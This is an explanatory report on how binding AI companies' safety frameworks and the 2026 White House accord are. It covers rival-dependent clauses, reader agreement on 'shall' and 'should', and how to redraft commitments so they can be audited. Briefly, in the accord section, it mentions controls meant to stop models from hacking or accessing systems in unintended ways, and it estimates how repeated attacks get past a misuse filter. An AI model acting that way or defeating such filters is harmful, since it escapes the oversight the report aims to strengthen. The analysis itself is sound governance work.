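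OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, also combines a recommendation with a requirement. It says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The sentence does not identify who should impose the requirement, and OpenAI does not impose it on itself there. The paper describes full safety cases, structured arguments about risk backed by evidence, as an "aspirational north star" and says OpenAI is working on a framework to codify the practices. The "should be required" sentence is best classified as a statement of intent about a future requirement.

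Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the baseline requirements of frontier AI laws, including those in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Having two documents does some of what a standards writer would do by using "must" for outside obligations and "shall" for the company's own. But the documents overlap in places, so a reviewer may find the same practice in both and still have to work out which parts are voluntary.

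### Clauses that depend on rivals

A permission elsewhere can greatly weaken a firm promise. OpenAI's statement that dangerous models "are required to have" effective safeguards does not mention that the requirement has an exception. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". According to The Decoder, OpenAI can do this only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI also promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, which an outsider could check, but OpenAI itself decides whether the other developer's safeguards are comparable and whether its own change would increase the risk.

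Anthropic puts the behaviour of its rivals into the conditions of its commitments. It promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations involving a "highly capable" model, which is one that has crossed its threshold for automated research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then has to have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk.
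- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It then has to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk.

Neither promise applies if Anthropic has two rivals at the same level, one careful and one careless. In that case Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing", which is only a statement of intent. This case is close to the one Anthropic gave as its reason for rewriting the policy, where one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections. A third commitment applies if a competitor adopts a much better protection at a cost Anthropic could match. Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to equal it but "will not necessarily delay".

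Some procedural requirements still apply. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the Risk Report explicitly. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve it. An auditor could check for that approval without judging the comparison. In April 2026, Anthropic also added a sentence clarifying that it remains free to pause in other circumstances. This permission had no effect because no other clause had forbidden a pause.

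Google DeepMind used a similar condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. That sentence weakens every firm statement about those protocols. Google DeepMind has since revised the framework.

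Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 used a definition to limit the company's promise to stop development. A model reached the highest risk level only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely, so the promise would not apply. The definition does not contain "may", so a reviewer who looked only for words of permission would miss this condition.

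Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry. If each company can relax its safeguards in response to another, one release with weak safeguards could let several companies lower their requirements without breaching their frameworks.

### Scores for twelve frameworks

The same evaluation, published in December 2025, provides a broader view of how much the frameworks commit companies to. Stelling and colleagues weighted 65 criteria, grouped them into four areas and scored every framework on each criterion, producing 780 judgements. They published each score with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so others can challenge it.

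The median framework scored 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54%, which the study calls the "peer ceiling".

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap between median and ceiling is largest for governance, where companies can borrow from other industries. The researchers suggest that analysing AI risk may depend on methods still in development. A company could turn its governance practices into "shall" statements fairly easily, but it would have less to specify in statements that limit risk. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

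Stelling and colleagues concluded that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. It was also unclear who had the final say on significant actions, and companies tended to promise to develop protections instead of specifying them in advance. "We shall develop safeguards" would count as a requirement, but a company could satisfy it with almost any research project.

The scores combine what a company covers with how specifically and strongly it commits. A low score could mean that a practice is missing or that it is described in weak terms, and a reader would need the published reasoning to find out which. The main scores also predate version 3 of Anthropic's framework, so Anthropic's 34% does not reflect the two columns in that version.

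### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is short enough to sort completely. Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term Trump has adopted for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that companies training and deploying frontier models "should establish four layers of controls and audits":

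1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

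If "should" had its ISO and IEC meaning, all four layers would be recommendations, and a company that never appointed an auditor would not be in breach. But the signatories committed themselves to the measures, and Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". The four layers need a flag because this commitment suggests that they are requirements, despite the verb. Mascellino also writes that the first and third layers "require" something and that the second and fourth "call for" it, but these verbs may be the reporter's choices, so an auditor would have to use the signed text.

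Two other statements are easier to classify. The companies' agreement to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices is a requirement, though "regularly" leaves the frequency to their discretion. The accord also includes a remark that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. This remark requires nothing of anyone, and ISO and IEC drafters would avoid "may" here because it expresses a possibility.

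The September accord had no deadlines. On 3 December 2026 the White House published five commitments with deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in a table in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*. Stan names SpaceX as the signatory instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. The last two columns of the table below apply the sorting procedure to her list.

| Deadline | Commitment | Force | What an outsider could check |
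|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Requirement | Whether the company names a team, though it could rename an existing one |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Requirement | Whether the company has appointed one, if it discloses the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Requirement | Whether a public announcement exists |
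| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Requirement | Very little without access to the company |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent committee of the board to meet and examine the company's compliance | Statement of intent | Whether the meeting took place, if the company discloses its date |

The classification of the first four is a judgement, because Stan lists the acts and says the companies committed to them, but doesn't give a "shall" or "will" for each. They are also voluntary, but they are more definite than the September text. "Hire an external auditor" has an actor, an act and a deadline, but no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. In September, the internal team and the board committee were also supposed to make sure that companies fixed the problems they found, but none of the five dated commitments mentions fixing anything.

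The two January commitments show that a strong verb does not make a commitment easy to check. The commitment to have minimum standards in place sounds firm, but the standards are internal and nobody has specified what the minimum is. A company could write one undemanding page and truthfully say that it had met the deadline. The board meeting is much easier to check, because it has a date, a list of people present and probably minutes. An auditor could quickly establish that no meeting had taken place by 31 January, but could not record a nonconformity, because the company had only aimed to hold one.

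## Checking that different readers sort the statements alike

One auditor could class OpenAI's instruction to "halt further development" as a requirement because of its verb, while another could class it as a recommendation because it appears under the heading "guidelines". If OpenAI had failed to halt when the instruction applied, the two auditors would reach different findings from the same evidence. An audit criterion is therefore useful only if readers agree on how binding it is. Researchers have measured such agreement mostly in medicine and privacy, and only a little for AI companies' commitments.

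### How readers rate "must", "should" and "may"

Clinical guidelines advise doctors with varying firmness, and guideline writers have long worried about whether their wording conveys how firm the advice is. Lomotan and colleagues tested this in a survey published in 2010. They invited all 1,332 people registered for the 2008 conference of a US government agency for healthcare research, and 445 replied. More than half of those who replied had experience of developing guidelines. Respondents read recommendations containing twelve terms and used a slider to rate how much obligation they thought the authors intended in each, from 0 ("no obligation") to 100 ("full obligation").

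"Must" had a median of 100, and the middle half of the answers spanned only 5 points. "May" had a median of 37 and "may consider" 33. Every other term fell in between, with wide, overlapping ranges.

These results fit the ISO and IEC convention poorly. Readers agreed most on "must", which ISO and IEC bar from requirements. They also rated "may" at more than a third of the full scale, although a permission in a standard carries no obligation. That reading makes sense in a guideline, because authors who mention a treatment usually think it is worth considering. Readers of a safety framework could make the same inference from "we may pause development" and expect more than the company has promised.

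*Obligation of guideline recommendations*, a later German survey by Weberschock, Dreher and colleagues, asked 136 guideline developers to rate how binding 13 German terms were and compared their answers with an earlier survey of guideline users. The developers gave "must" and "must not" similarly high ratings but agreed less about "soll" and "sollte", which the researchers translate as "shall" and "should". They also rated "soll" 8.7 points more binding than users did. The researchers attribute such differences to the developers' knowledge of the rules for wording recommendations. A convention that only the writers know can therefore widen the gap between what they mean and what readers understand.

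Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence-informed language*, asked 1,081 doctors and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries how they would act on a treatment recommendation. When the recommendation was strong, 87% said they would treat every eligible patient. When it was weak, 9% said they would treat every eligible patient, 47% would treat selected patients and 44% would only consider treatment. A quarter could not say how many patients out of 100 they would treat. Students and doctors gave largely similar answers, so experience did not seem to help much.

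Some of that spread is intentional. *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk Allergy*, which defines its own terms, tells clinicians that a conditional recommendation will lead to different choices for different patients. Two doctors could agree that a recommendation is conditional and still treat different numbers of people. An auditor needs to know how the doctors classify the recommendation, which Griebenow and colleagues did not quite measure.

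Readers can also agree on the force of a statement but disagree about the act it applies to. In *To neutrally offer or strongly recommend?*, a study of Norwegian general practitioners, one doctor argued that a guideline on diabetes in pregnancy told him only to offer a test, not to recommend it. A colleague replied that there was a strong recommendation to offer it. They could both be right, because a guideline can strongly recommend offering a test without telling doctors to recommend the test itself. Similarly, "The company shall consider pausing" requires the company only to consider a pause, though many readers will remember it as a promise to pause.

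Clear wording seems to change behaviour. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study by Grol and colleagues in which Dutch general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. The clear recommendations may simply have been easier to follow. But the same review cites an experiment with written cases of back pain, in which specific guidelines led to more appropriate test orders than vague ones. That improvement came from more specific instructions, which changing the verb would not provide.

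### Vague words in privacy policies

Privacy policies are closer to safety frameworks than clinical guidelines are, since a company writes them about its own conduct and has reasons to leave itself room. Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues (2016), in *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation*, developed a method for scoring how vague a policy is. It draws on a list of 40 vague terms in four groups:

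- 9 express a condition, such as "as needed" and "appropriate".
- 12 generalise, such as "typically" and "mostly".
- 8 are modal, such as "may", "might" and "possibly".
- 11 leave a quantity open, such as "some" and "certain".

Rules about verbs affect only the modal group, so a company could use "shall" correctly and still write "we shall typically test most models as needed".

Bhatia, Breaux and colleagues (2016), in *A Theory of Vagueness and Privacy Risk Perception*, had people compare vague terms in pairs and used the results to rank the terms by vagueness, both singly and in combination. In further surveys, vaguer statements made users less willing to accept privacy risks and share their data. So readers notice vagueness and can rank it, but the study did not test whether two readers would agree that a particular statement binds the company.

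The choice of readers matters too. Bradley, in *Privacy Policy Indeterminacy*, points out that a company's own decision makers are the people who most often interpret its privacy policy. The policy constrains them only if even a company-friendly reading requires them to protect consumers' data. Outside readers who all assumed good faith could agree almost perfectly about a safety framework and still misjudge how the developer will read it. At least one reader should therefore read each statement as the company's lawyers would.

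### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of statements that two readers put in the same class. It flatters them, because they would agree on some statements even if they sorted at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance given how often each reader uses each class. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

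Suppose two readers sort 60 statements from a framework as requirements, recommendations or statements of intent.

| | B: requirement | B: recommendation | B: intent | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: requirement | 20 | 3 | 5 | 28 |
| A: recommendation | 3 | 9 | 2 | 14 |
| A: intent | 1 | 4 | 13 | 18 |
| B's total | 24 | 16 | 20 | 60 |

They agree on the 42 statements along the diagonal (20 + 9 + 13), so p_o is 42/60, or 0.70. To find the chance agreement, multiply the two readers' shares for each class and add the results:

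p_e = (28/60 × 24/60) + (14/60 × 16/60) + (18/60 × 20/60) ≈ 0.187 + 0.062 + 0.100 ≈ 0.349

κ = (0.70 − 0.349) / (1 − 0.349) ≈ 0.54

On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These bands are conventions. The estimate is also rough because it is based on only 60 statements, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.72.

The table is more useful to an auditor than the single figure because it shows that in 12 of the 18 disagreements, one reader saw a requirement and the other did not. Suppose the developer had breached all 32 statements that at least one reader called a requirement. Both readers would record nonconformities for 20. Reader A would add 8 more and reader B would add 4 different ones, so more than a third of the possible findings would depend on who did the audit. That is too many to justify a public accusation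 based on one person's reading. But the readers can now settle those 12 statements before anyone looks at the evidence.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly everything falls into one class, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns. Suppose two readers sort 60 governance commitments, almost all beginning "we will". Both call 55 of them requirements, each reader calls another two requirements that the other does not, and they agree that the last one is something else. They agree on 93% of the statements, but expected chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only about 0.30. Reviewers should publish the percentage and the full table alongside kappa.

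How well readers agree about real documents depends a lot on the question they are asked. In *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* (2026), two researchers checked 91 websites' privacy policies for four specific points, such as how long the company keeps personal data. Their kappa was 0.71 overall, and it rose as they discussed disagreements and definitions.

*Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) set a harder task, closer to judging a statement's force. Two people separately sorted 75 cases into five classes under Australian universities' rules on generative AI. They agreed on 43 (kappa 0.395). Half of the 32 disagreements were over whether conduct was "clearly prohibited" or only a "potential policy breach", and ten more were between "indeterminate" and "permitted with conditions". The same two people reached a kappa of 0.82 on disclosure.

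### Language models as readers

Reviewers will be tempted to use a language model as the second reader because it can sort a long framework in minutes. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) tested a small open model, Mistral 7B, on 443 rules from the policies of the Asian Institute of Technology. The model correctly labelled 86.9% of them as obligations, permissions or prohibitions, with a kappa of 0.71. Three people labelling a sample of 50 rules reached 0.84 on a version of kappa for more than two readers.

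"May" caused the most trouble. The model misclassified 22 of the 75 permissions as obligations, which Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute to the word's double use for permission and possibility. The researchers also found twelve rules that the human labels wrongly marked as permissions, including two prohibitions written with "may not".

The model did far worse on 200 clauses from leases. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels, fell from an average of 0.81 across the classes to 0.37. For permissions, it was 0.04. Leases often grant permission with "Tenant shall be entitled to", where an ISO or IEC drafter would write "may", and the model labelled these clauses as obligations because of the "shall".

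Stronger models have done better on legal text. In *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), models including DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct label to every legal term they extracted, compared with 47 out of 49 for an earlier system. They were less reliable at finding the terms. The highest precision of any configuration was 86%, and the highest recall was 84%. This suggests that splitting a safety framework into statements may need more human checking than labelling the statements.

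Models can also give the verb too much weight. In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) inserted words such as "must" and "should" into everyday sentences that expressed no real duty. GPT-4o then classed 98% of the sentences as statements of obligation, up from 2%. People were also swayed, but less. On a scale from 0 to 5, their average rating rose from 1.9 to 3.3, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.1 to 4.9. The human ratings also varied more after the change, which suggests that a misplaced obligation word makes people disagree more.

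GPT-4o and Mistral 7B are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these error rates are a poor guide to what a reviewer would get now. It is still worth testing whether a model relies on keywords. Such a model would do well on a document whose writers used every verb as defined, but it would misclassify the "shall" in Anthropic's policy that only helps define a term.

### Tests on AI companies' commitments

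The evidence from medicine and privacy only partly applies to safety frameworks. Clinical guidelines advise other people, so they rarely use "we will", the most common form of promise in a safety framework. Doctors also read them to choose a treatment, not to check whether anyone has breached them. Privacy policies are closer in form to safety frameworks, but the experiments on them mainly measured vagueness and willingness to share data.

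The closest test with human readers used an older set of promises, the 2023 White House commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). They named ambiguity in the commitments' wording as a core source of disagreement, along with uneven detail in what companies had published.

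Wang and colleagues call 75.6% substantial agreement, but researchers choosing between only two scores would often agree by chance. The final scores average 53%. If each researcher initially gave passes at about that rate, they would have agreed on about half the combinations by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0.51. The researchers were also judging whether companies had kept their commitments, not how strongly the text bound the companies.

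In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) sorted clauses by whether the framework demands, requests, encourages or allows something, and concluded that it demands no risk evaluation. They report no test of whether a second reader would sort the clauses the same way.

A reader using their definitions would disagree widely with one using those of ISO and IEC. Coggins and colleagues define a demand as something that nobody can work around, and they stress that the framework is materially just a PDF file. An ISO or IEC requirement doesn't have to be impossible to work around, so OpenAI's statement that certain models "are required to have" safeguards would qualify. Coggins and colleagues also class the sentence saying that OpenAI's board "may reverse a decision" as a request, whereas under ISO and IEC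 rules it is a permission. These disagreements would come from the different definitions, not from careless reading, so a kappa calculated between the two readers would be little evidence about OpenAI's drafting.

*Silent Revision* (2026) classifies the changes that frontier developers have made to their frameworks and reports tests of agreement between coders. But the second coders were all language models, and no human coded independently of the author. Even among the models, agreement fell below the usual threshold on whether a company had announced a change, because they drew the line between "announced" and "partially announced" differently. The author has released the materials so that others can add human labels. Stelling and colleagues also list subjective judgement among the limitations of their 780 scores.

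Nobody appears to have published a test in which independent human readers sort the statements of an AI safety framework by how binding they are. In an inexpensive version, researchers could give two groups of readers the same 60 statements, supply only one group with definitions, and use kappa to compare how well the readers in each group agree. They could also include a version of the statements rewritten with "shall", "should" and "may" to see whether the new verbs improved agreement beyond what the definitions achieved.

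### What a declared vocabulary could change

Definitions would probably most help readers who are willing to look words up. Writers who lack a fixed vocabulary use many different verbs. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* counted 42 main verbs in 448 recommendations. A fixed vocabulary can make sorting almost mechanical. *Flying blind?*, a review of guidelines on chronic diseases, could assign a strength to 59 of 60 recommendations from German guidelines that use three set grades.

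However, the words have to come with their definitions. *Flying blind?* translates the German grades as "should", "ought to" and "may be considered". ISO and IEC treat "should" and "ought to" as equivalents, so a reader who applied their tables would merge two distinct German grades.

Journalists, customers and many employees will ignore the standards' definition of "should" and read the word as they always have, and the surveys suggest that they will read it in different ways. Trained auditors could still agree among themselves, which may be enough for an audit finding. Their agreement would not prevent a public argument in which the company cites the definition and its critics cite ordinary English.

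Definitions also can't fix a text whose drafters misuse the verbs. If a developer adopted the ISO and IEC terms but wrote "the safety team shall be entitled to delay a release", a reader who followed the definitions strictly would record a requirement, while a sensible reader would record a permission. The definitions would have created a disagreement over a sentence that was clear in ordinary English. Before publication, a developer could have two people who did not draft the framework classify its statements, then rewrite any they classified differently.

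## Rewriting a commitment so that it can be checked

Readers can agree that a statement is a requirement and still be unable to tell whether the company met it. Safety frameworks commonly contain sentences like this invented one: "We will regularly evaluate our models and apply appropriate safeguards before deployment." A drafter following the ISO and IEC convention could change it to "The company shall regularly evaluate its models and apply appropriate safeguards before deployment." The new wording makes clear that the company has bound itself, but not what it must do to comply. One company could give each model a month of expert testing, another could run a short automated quiz once a year, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

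### The parts of a testable requirement

To meet the ISO and IEC rule on verifiability, a company writing about its own conduct usually has to settle seven details.

| Part | What the drafter has to settle | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who has to act | "We", so nobody in particular |
| Act | What they do, closely enough that two people would do the same thing | "Evaluate", without naming a test |
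| Trigger | Which event sets off the duty | "Deployment", which may or may not include use by the company's own staff |
| Measure or threshold | Which result counts as a pass or calls for further action | None, only the word "appropriate" |
| Deadline | By when, or how often | "Regularly" for testing; "before deployment" for safeguards and perhaps for testing too |
| Record | Which document shows what happened | None |
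| Decider | Who settles doubtful cases | The company, by default |

Triggers can be hard to write. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a US federal law on frontier AI. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, Khan (2026) examines what each provision would need in order to work. One provision would require companies to report "critical safety incidents". Khan notes that Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but four years later the country still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. Khan wants the AI provision to have a definition, a time limit, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality.

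A deadline also needs a rule for what happens if it is missed. Under OpenAI's proposal, a government body would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline. Developers would therefore be most likely to release models before evaluation was finished when the evaluators were busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension instead. A developer writing its own framework also has to say whether a release waits for an unfinished test.

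Who decides matters most when a company is judging itself. Under the same proposal, a developer would write its safety framework, write the report on it and choose what to redact. Khan wants the developer to file an unredacted copy with a regulator and someone else to rule on disputed redactions.

### What accountants ask of criteria

Accountants have long had to decide whether a client's promises are definite enough to check. Their international standard for assurance on matters other than past accounts is ISAE 3000, or in full the IAASB's *Assurance Engagements Other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information*. The IAASB is the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. Before accepting an engagement, an accountant has to be satisfied that the criteria are suitable, and "vague descriptions of expectations" do not qualify. Suitable criteria have five characteristics:

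- **Relevance.** They produce information that helps the intended users make decisions.
- **Completeness.** They do not leave out factors that could reasonably affect those decisions.
- **Reliability.** Different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances reach reasonably consistent results.
- **Neutrality.** They produce information free from bias.
- **Understandability.** The intended users can understand the result.

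The seven parts of a testable requirement improve reliability more than the other characteristics. A developer could specify a biological test down to the hour and still fail on relevance, because the test measures textbook knowledge rather than the model's ability to help with a weapon. It could also fail on completeness, because the framework has no similar test for cyberattacks. Neutrality is particularly difficult when a company chooses its own test. The IAASB considers an engagement more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users selected or helped to select the criteria. It also presumes that criteria are suitable if they come from the law or from recognised experts following an open process, but this presumption does not extend to a developer's own framework.

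ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, offers accountants a test for regulations that may be too vague. If two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as "properly prepared" under a regulation, it is probably too vague to use alone. The example sentence fails this test because the month of expert testing and the yearly quiz would both satisfy it.

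ICAEW also warns that ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing information security, is not suitable by itself. An organisation first has to turn it into control objectives specific to its own business. This suggests that standards vocabulary may not be enough, because ISO/IEC 27001 already uses "shall" exactly as the drafting rules prescribe. Certification bodies do audit organisations against it, so ICAEW's view reflects the stricter needs of an accountant who has to give an opinion to outside users. The difficulty remains, though, because the standard requires an organisation to choose its controls according to its risks, and two organisations can choose very differently.

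An accountant cannot make up for unsuitable criteria by offering weaker assurance, because according to ICAEW, criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough engagement are equally unsuitable for a limited one. If only one part of a subject has suitable criteria, however, an accountant can report on that part, and may need to make clear that the report does not cover the rest. A developer could therefore begin with a few well-drafted commitments. It could also have only its best work examined. The IAASB advises practitioners to consider whether a client has left out significant activities with worse results.

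### "As appropriate"

Discretionary qualifiers are the main reason the example is hard to check. "Regularly" leaves the timing open and "appropriate" leaves the standard open. Others, such as "where feasible", let the company decide whether the duty applies at all.

In the Seoul commitments, each signatory agreed to assess the risks of its frontier models across their life cycle, including "as appropriate, before and during training". This phrase has at least two readings. Companies might always have to assess risk before and during training, in whatever way suits the model. Or they might have to do so only when they think it appropriate, in which case a company that never assessed a model before training it could still claim to have complied. Changing the verb to "shall" would leave both readings open.

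Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, approaches this commitment from its practical side. He reads it together with another Seoul commitment, to be open about how the company is carrying out its promises, and works out what a company could disclose before a large training run:

- when it expects training to begin and end
- how much computing power it expects to use
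- what the training data contain, for example biological sequences, and how it has guarded against tampering
- how capable it expects the model to be, and whether the model will approach a risk threshold
- how it will monitor capabilities and risks during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it, how large it is and what powers it
- what physical, personnel and cybersecurity measures it has taken
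- which internal and external groups will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

A checker can do much more with this list than with the original phrase, comparing some items with each other and others with later events. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between a model's capability and the computing power and data that go into it, so a checker could question a company that announced an enormous training run but predicted a modest model. If a company said that an outside laboratory would have six weeks to test the model, anyone who obtained the dates could see whether the laboratory got that long. Belfield answers the complaint that disclosure would be a burden by pointing out that companies already have all this information before they start such an expensive project.

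He is less definite about who should see which information. The transparency commitment exempts disclosures that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". For security measures, he suggests that a company could say publicly whether its protection is sufficient and give its home government the details. For training dates, computing power, data and expected capability, he sets out the drawbacks and benefits of disclosure but doesn't weigh them against each other. Under the Seoul text, the company makes that judgment.

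Belfield's list is also about disclosure, so a company could supply all eight items after a careless risk assessment. To turn the list into a requirement, a drafter would have to add a trigger and a deadline, such as "at least 30 days before any training run that the company expects to be its largest yet", and say what an adequate assessment contains.

Drafters sometimes have good reason to use qualifiers. The Seoul text had to suit sixteen companies with different products, and no drafter can foresee every case. Where a number is possible, it is usually the best replacement, such as "every six months" for "regularly". Where it is not, the drafter can keep the qualifier and add a minimum, as in "appropriate safeguards, including at least those the company applied to its previous model". The drafter can also require the company to record its judgement. For example, "The company shall test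 each model where feasible" can become "The company shall test each model unless its safety officer has recorded, before release, why testing was not feasible." The officer still has discretion, but an auditor who finds an untested model and no such record can report a nonconformity without arguing about feasibility.

### The example rewritten in three ways

The following versions of the example use invented numbers. In all of them, "release" means giving anyone outside the company access to the model.

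**As a requirement**

> The head of evaluations shall run version 4 of the biological test on each model before release and every six months while the model remains available. If a model scores 60% or higher, the company shall withhold it, or suspend access within seven days, until its misuse filter blocks at least 95% of the prompts in a sealed set of attacks. The head of evaluations shall file a dated report within five working days of each test. If staff disagree about whether an update counts as a new model, the outside reviewer shall decide in writing before release.

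An auditor could find a nonconformity with any of these four sentences, and the company would know in advance what the auditor would check. However, the rewrite covers only biology, whereas the original sentence, though vague, applied to every danger. The company would need similar commitments for cyberattacks and all other dangers. The rewrite also requires no safeguards for a model that scores 59%, which gives the company a reason to keep scores just below the threshold.

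A testable threshold can also be too lenient. If every attack had an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who tried twenty times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The company could pass every audit with a filter that doesn't stop persistent attackers.

**As a recommendation with a duty to explain**

> The company should complete the biological test before release, and should withhold any model that scores 60% or higher until its filter blocks 95% of the sealed attacks. If the company departs from either recommendation, it shall publish a notice at least seven days before release. In the notice, the company shall state what it is not doing, why, who approved the departure, what it is doing instead and when it expects to comply.

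This version suits a test that nobody fully trusts yet. If the test turned out to be faulty, the company could say so and use a better one without breaching its commitment or rewriting its framework. The notice would give outsiders a week to object and would put an executive's name to the decision. But the company could release a dangerous model for a bad reason, and as long as it published the reason on time, the auditor would have no breach to report. The notice might also have to leave out details useful to an attacker, which would make the explanation harder to judge.

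**As a permission with limits**

> The company may release an update before repeating the biological test only if the previous version scored below 40% on it within the past six months and the update added less than 10% to the computing power used in training. The company shall complete the test within 14 days of release, and shall suspend access on the fifteenth day if it has not.

This only makes sense as an exception to the requirement above. Its advantage is that it replaces "where appropriate" with specific limits. Developers update their models often, and a rule that delayed every small update would probably not last. The weakness is that users could have a dangerous model for two weeks before anyone tested it. A company could also divide a large upgrade into small ones: eight successive updates of 9% each would almost double the computing power, and each could reach users before it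 was tested. The drafter could prevent this by measuring growth from the last model that the company tested before release.

### Comply or explain

An auditor cannot find a company in breach of a plain "should", because it is only a recommendation. A comply-or-explain rule makes the recommendation auditable by requiring a company that does not follow it to explain why, so a company that neither follows it nor explains is in breach. A drafter therefore needs "should" for the course of action and "shall" for the explanation.

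Company law has used this arrangement for decades. A British committee chaired by Adrian Cadbury proposed it in 1992 for listed companies, whose boards would report against a code of good practice. Many other European countries later adopted similar rules.

The results have been mixed. *Corporate governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) studied 245 British companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance with the code rose, but that companies departing from it frequently gave standard, uninformative explanations. In a 2009 study of corporate governance for the European Commission, RiskMetrics and its partners judged that companies had not sufficiently explained more than 60% of the departures examined. Some companies only mentioned the departure, and others gave a general reason that could have applied to any company.

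In 2014 the Commission responded by recommending that a company explain how it departed from the code, why, how it reached the decision, when it expects to comply if the departure is temporary, and what it did instead. The notice in the second version above follows this pattern. With such a list, an auditor can quickly see whether the company has named an approver or a date, but the list can't guarantee a good reason. A company could write "We judged that the test was no longer informative", which might be a sound scientific judgement or an excuse.

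Shareholders who dislike an explanation can vote against the directors or sell their shares, yet they have accepted many empty explanations. Members of the public who own no shares in a developer can do neither, so explanations in safety frameworks could easily be worse unless an outside reviewer can send back inadequate ones.

### METR's model wording

METR has tried to write commitments that developers could copy. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), revised that November, takes the viewpoint of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. METR put it in the public domain.

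METR's timing rules for an imaginary developer come close to a testable requirement. The developer promises quick evaluations at several points, including at every doubling of "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for more efficient methods), after each later phase of training, and before new teams or tools get access to the model. It also promises a full risk assessment before release and, for its most capable models, at least every six months. METR uses "we will" throughout, but the rules are much easier to check than the example with "shall" would be.

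A few weak points remain. The triggers for quick evaluations are "appropriate" points, followed by a list that ends in "and/or", so a company could argue that it only had to use some of them. The six-month rule has three exceptions. One depends on a forecast that the developer will release a more capable model in less than a month, and METR's wording leaves open whether the developer is in breach if the launch slips. Another applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is a judgement about risk.

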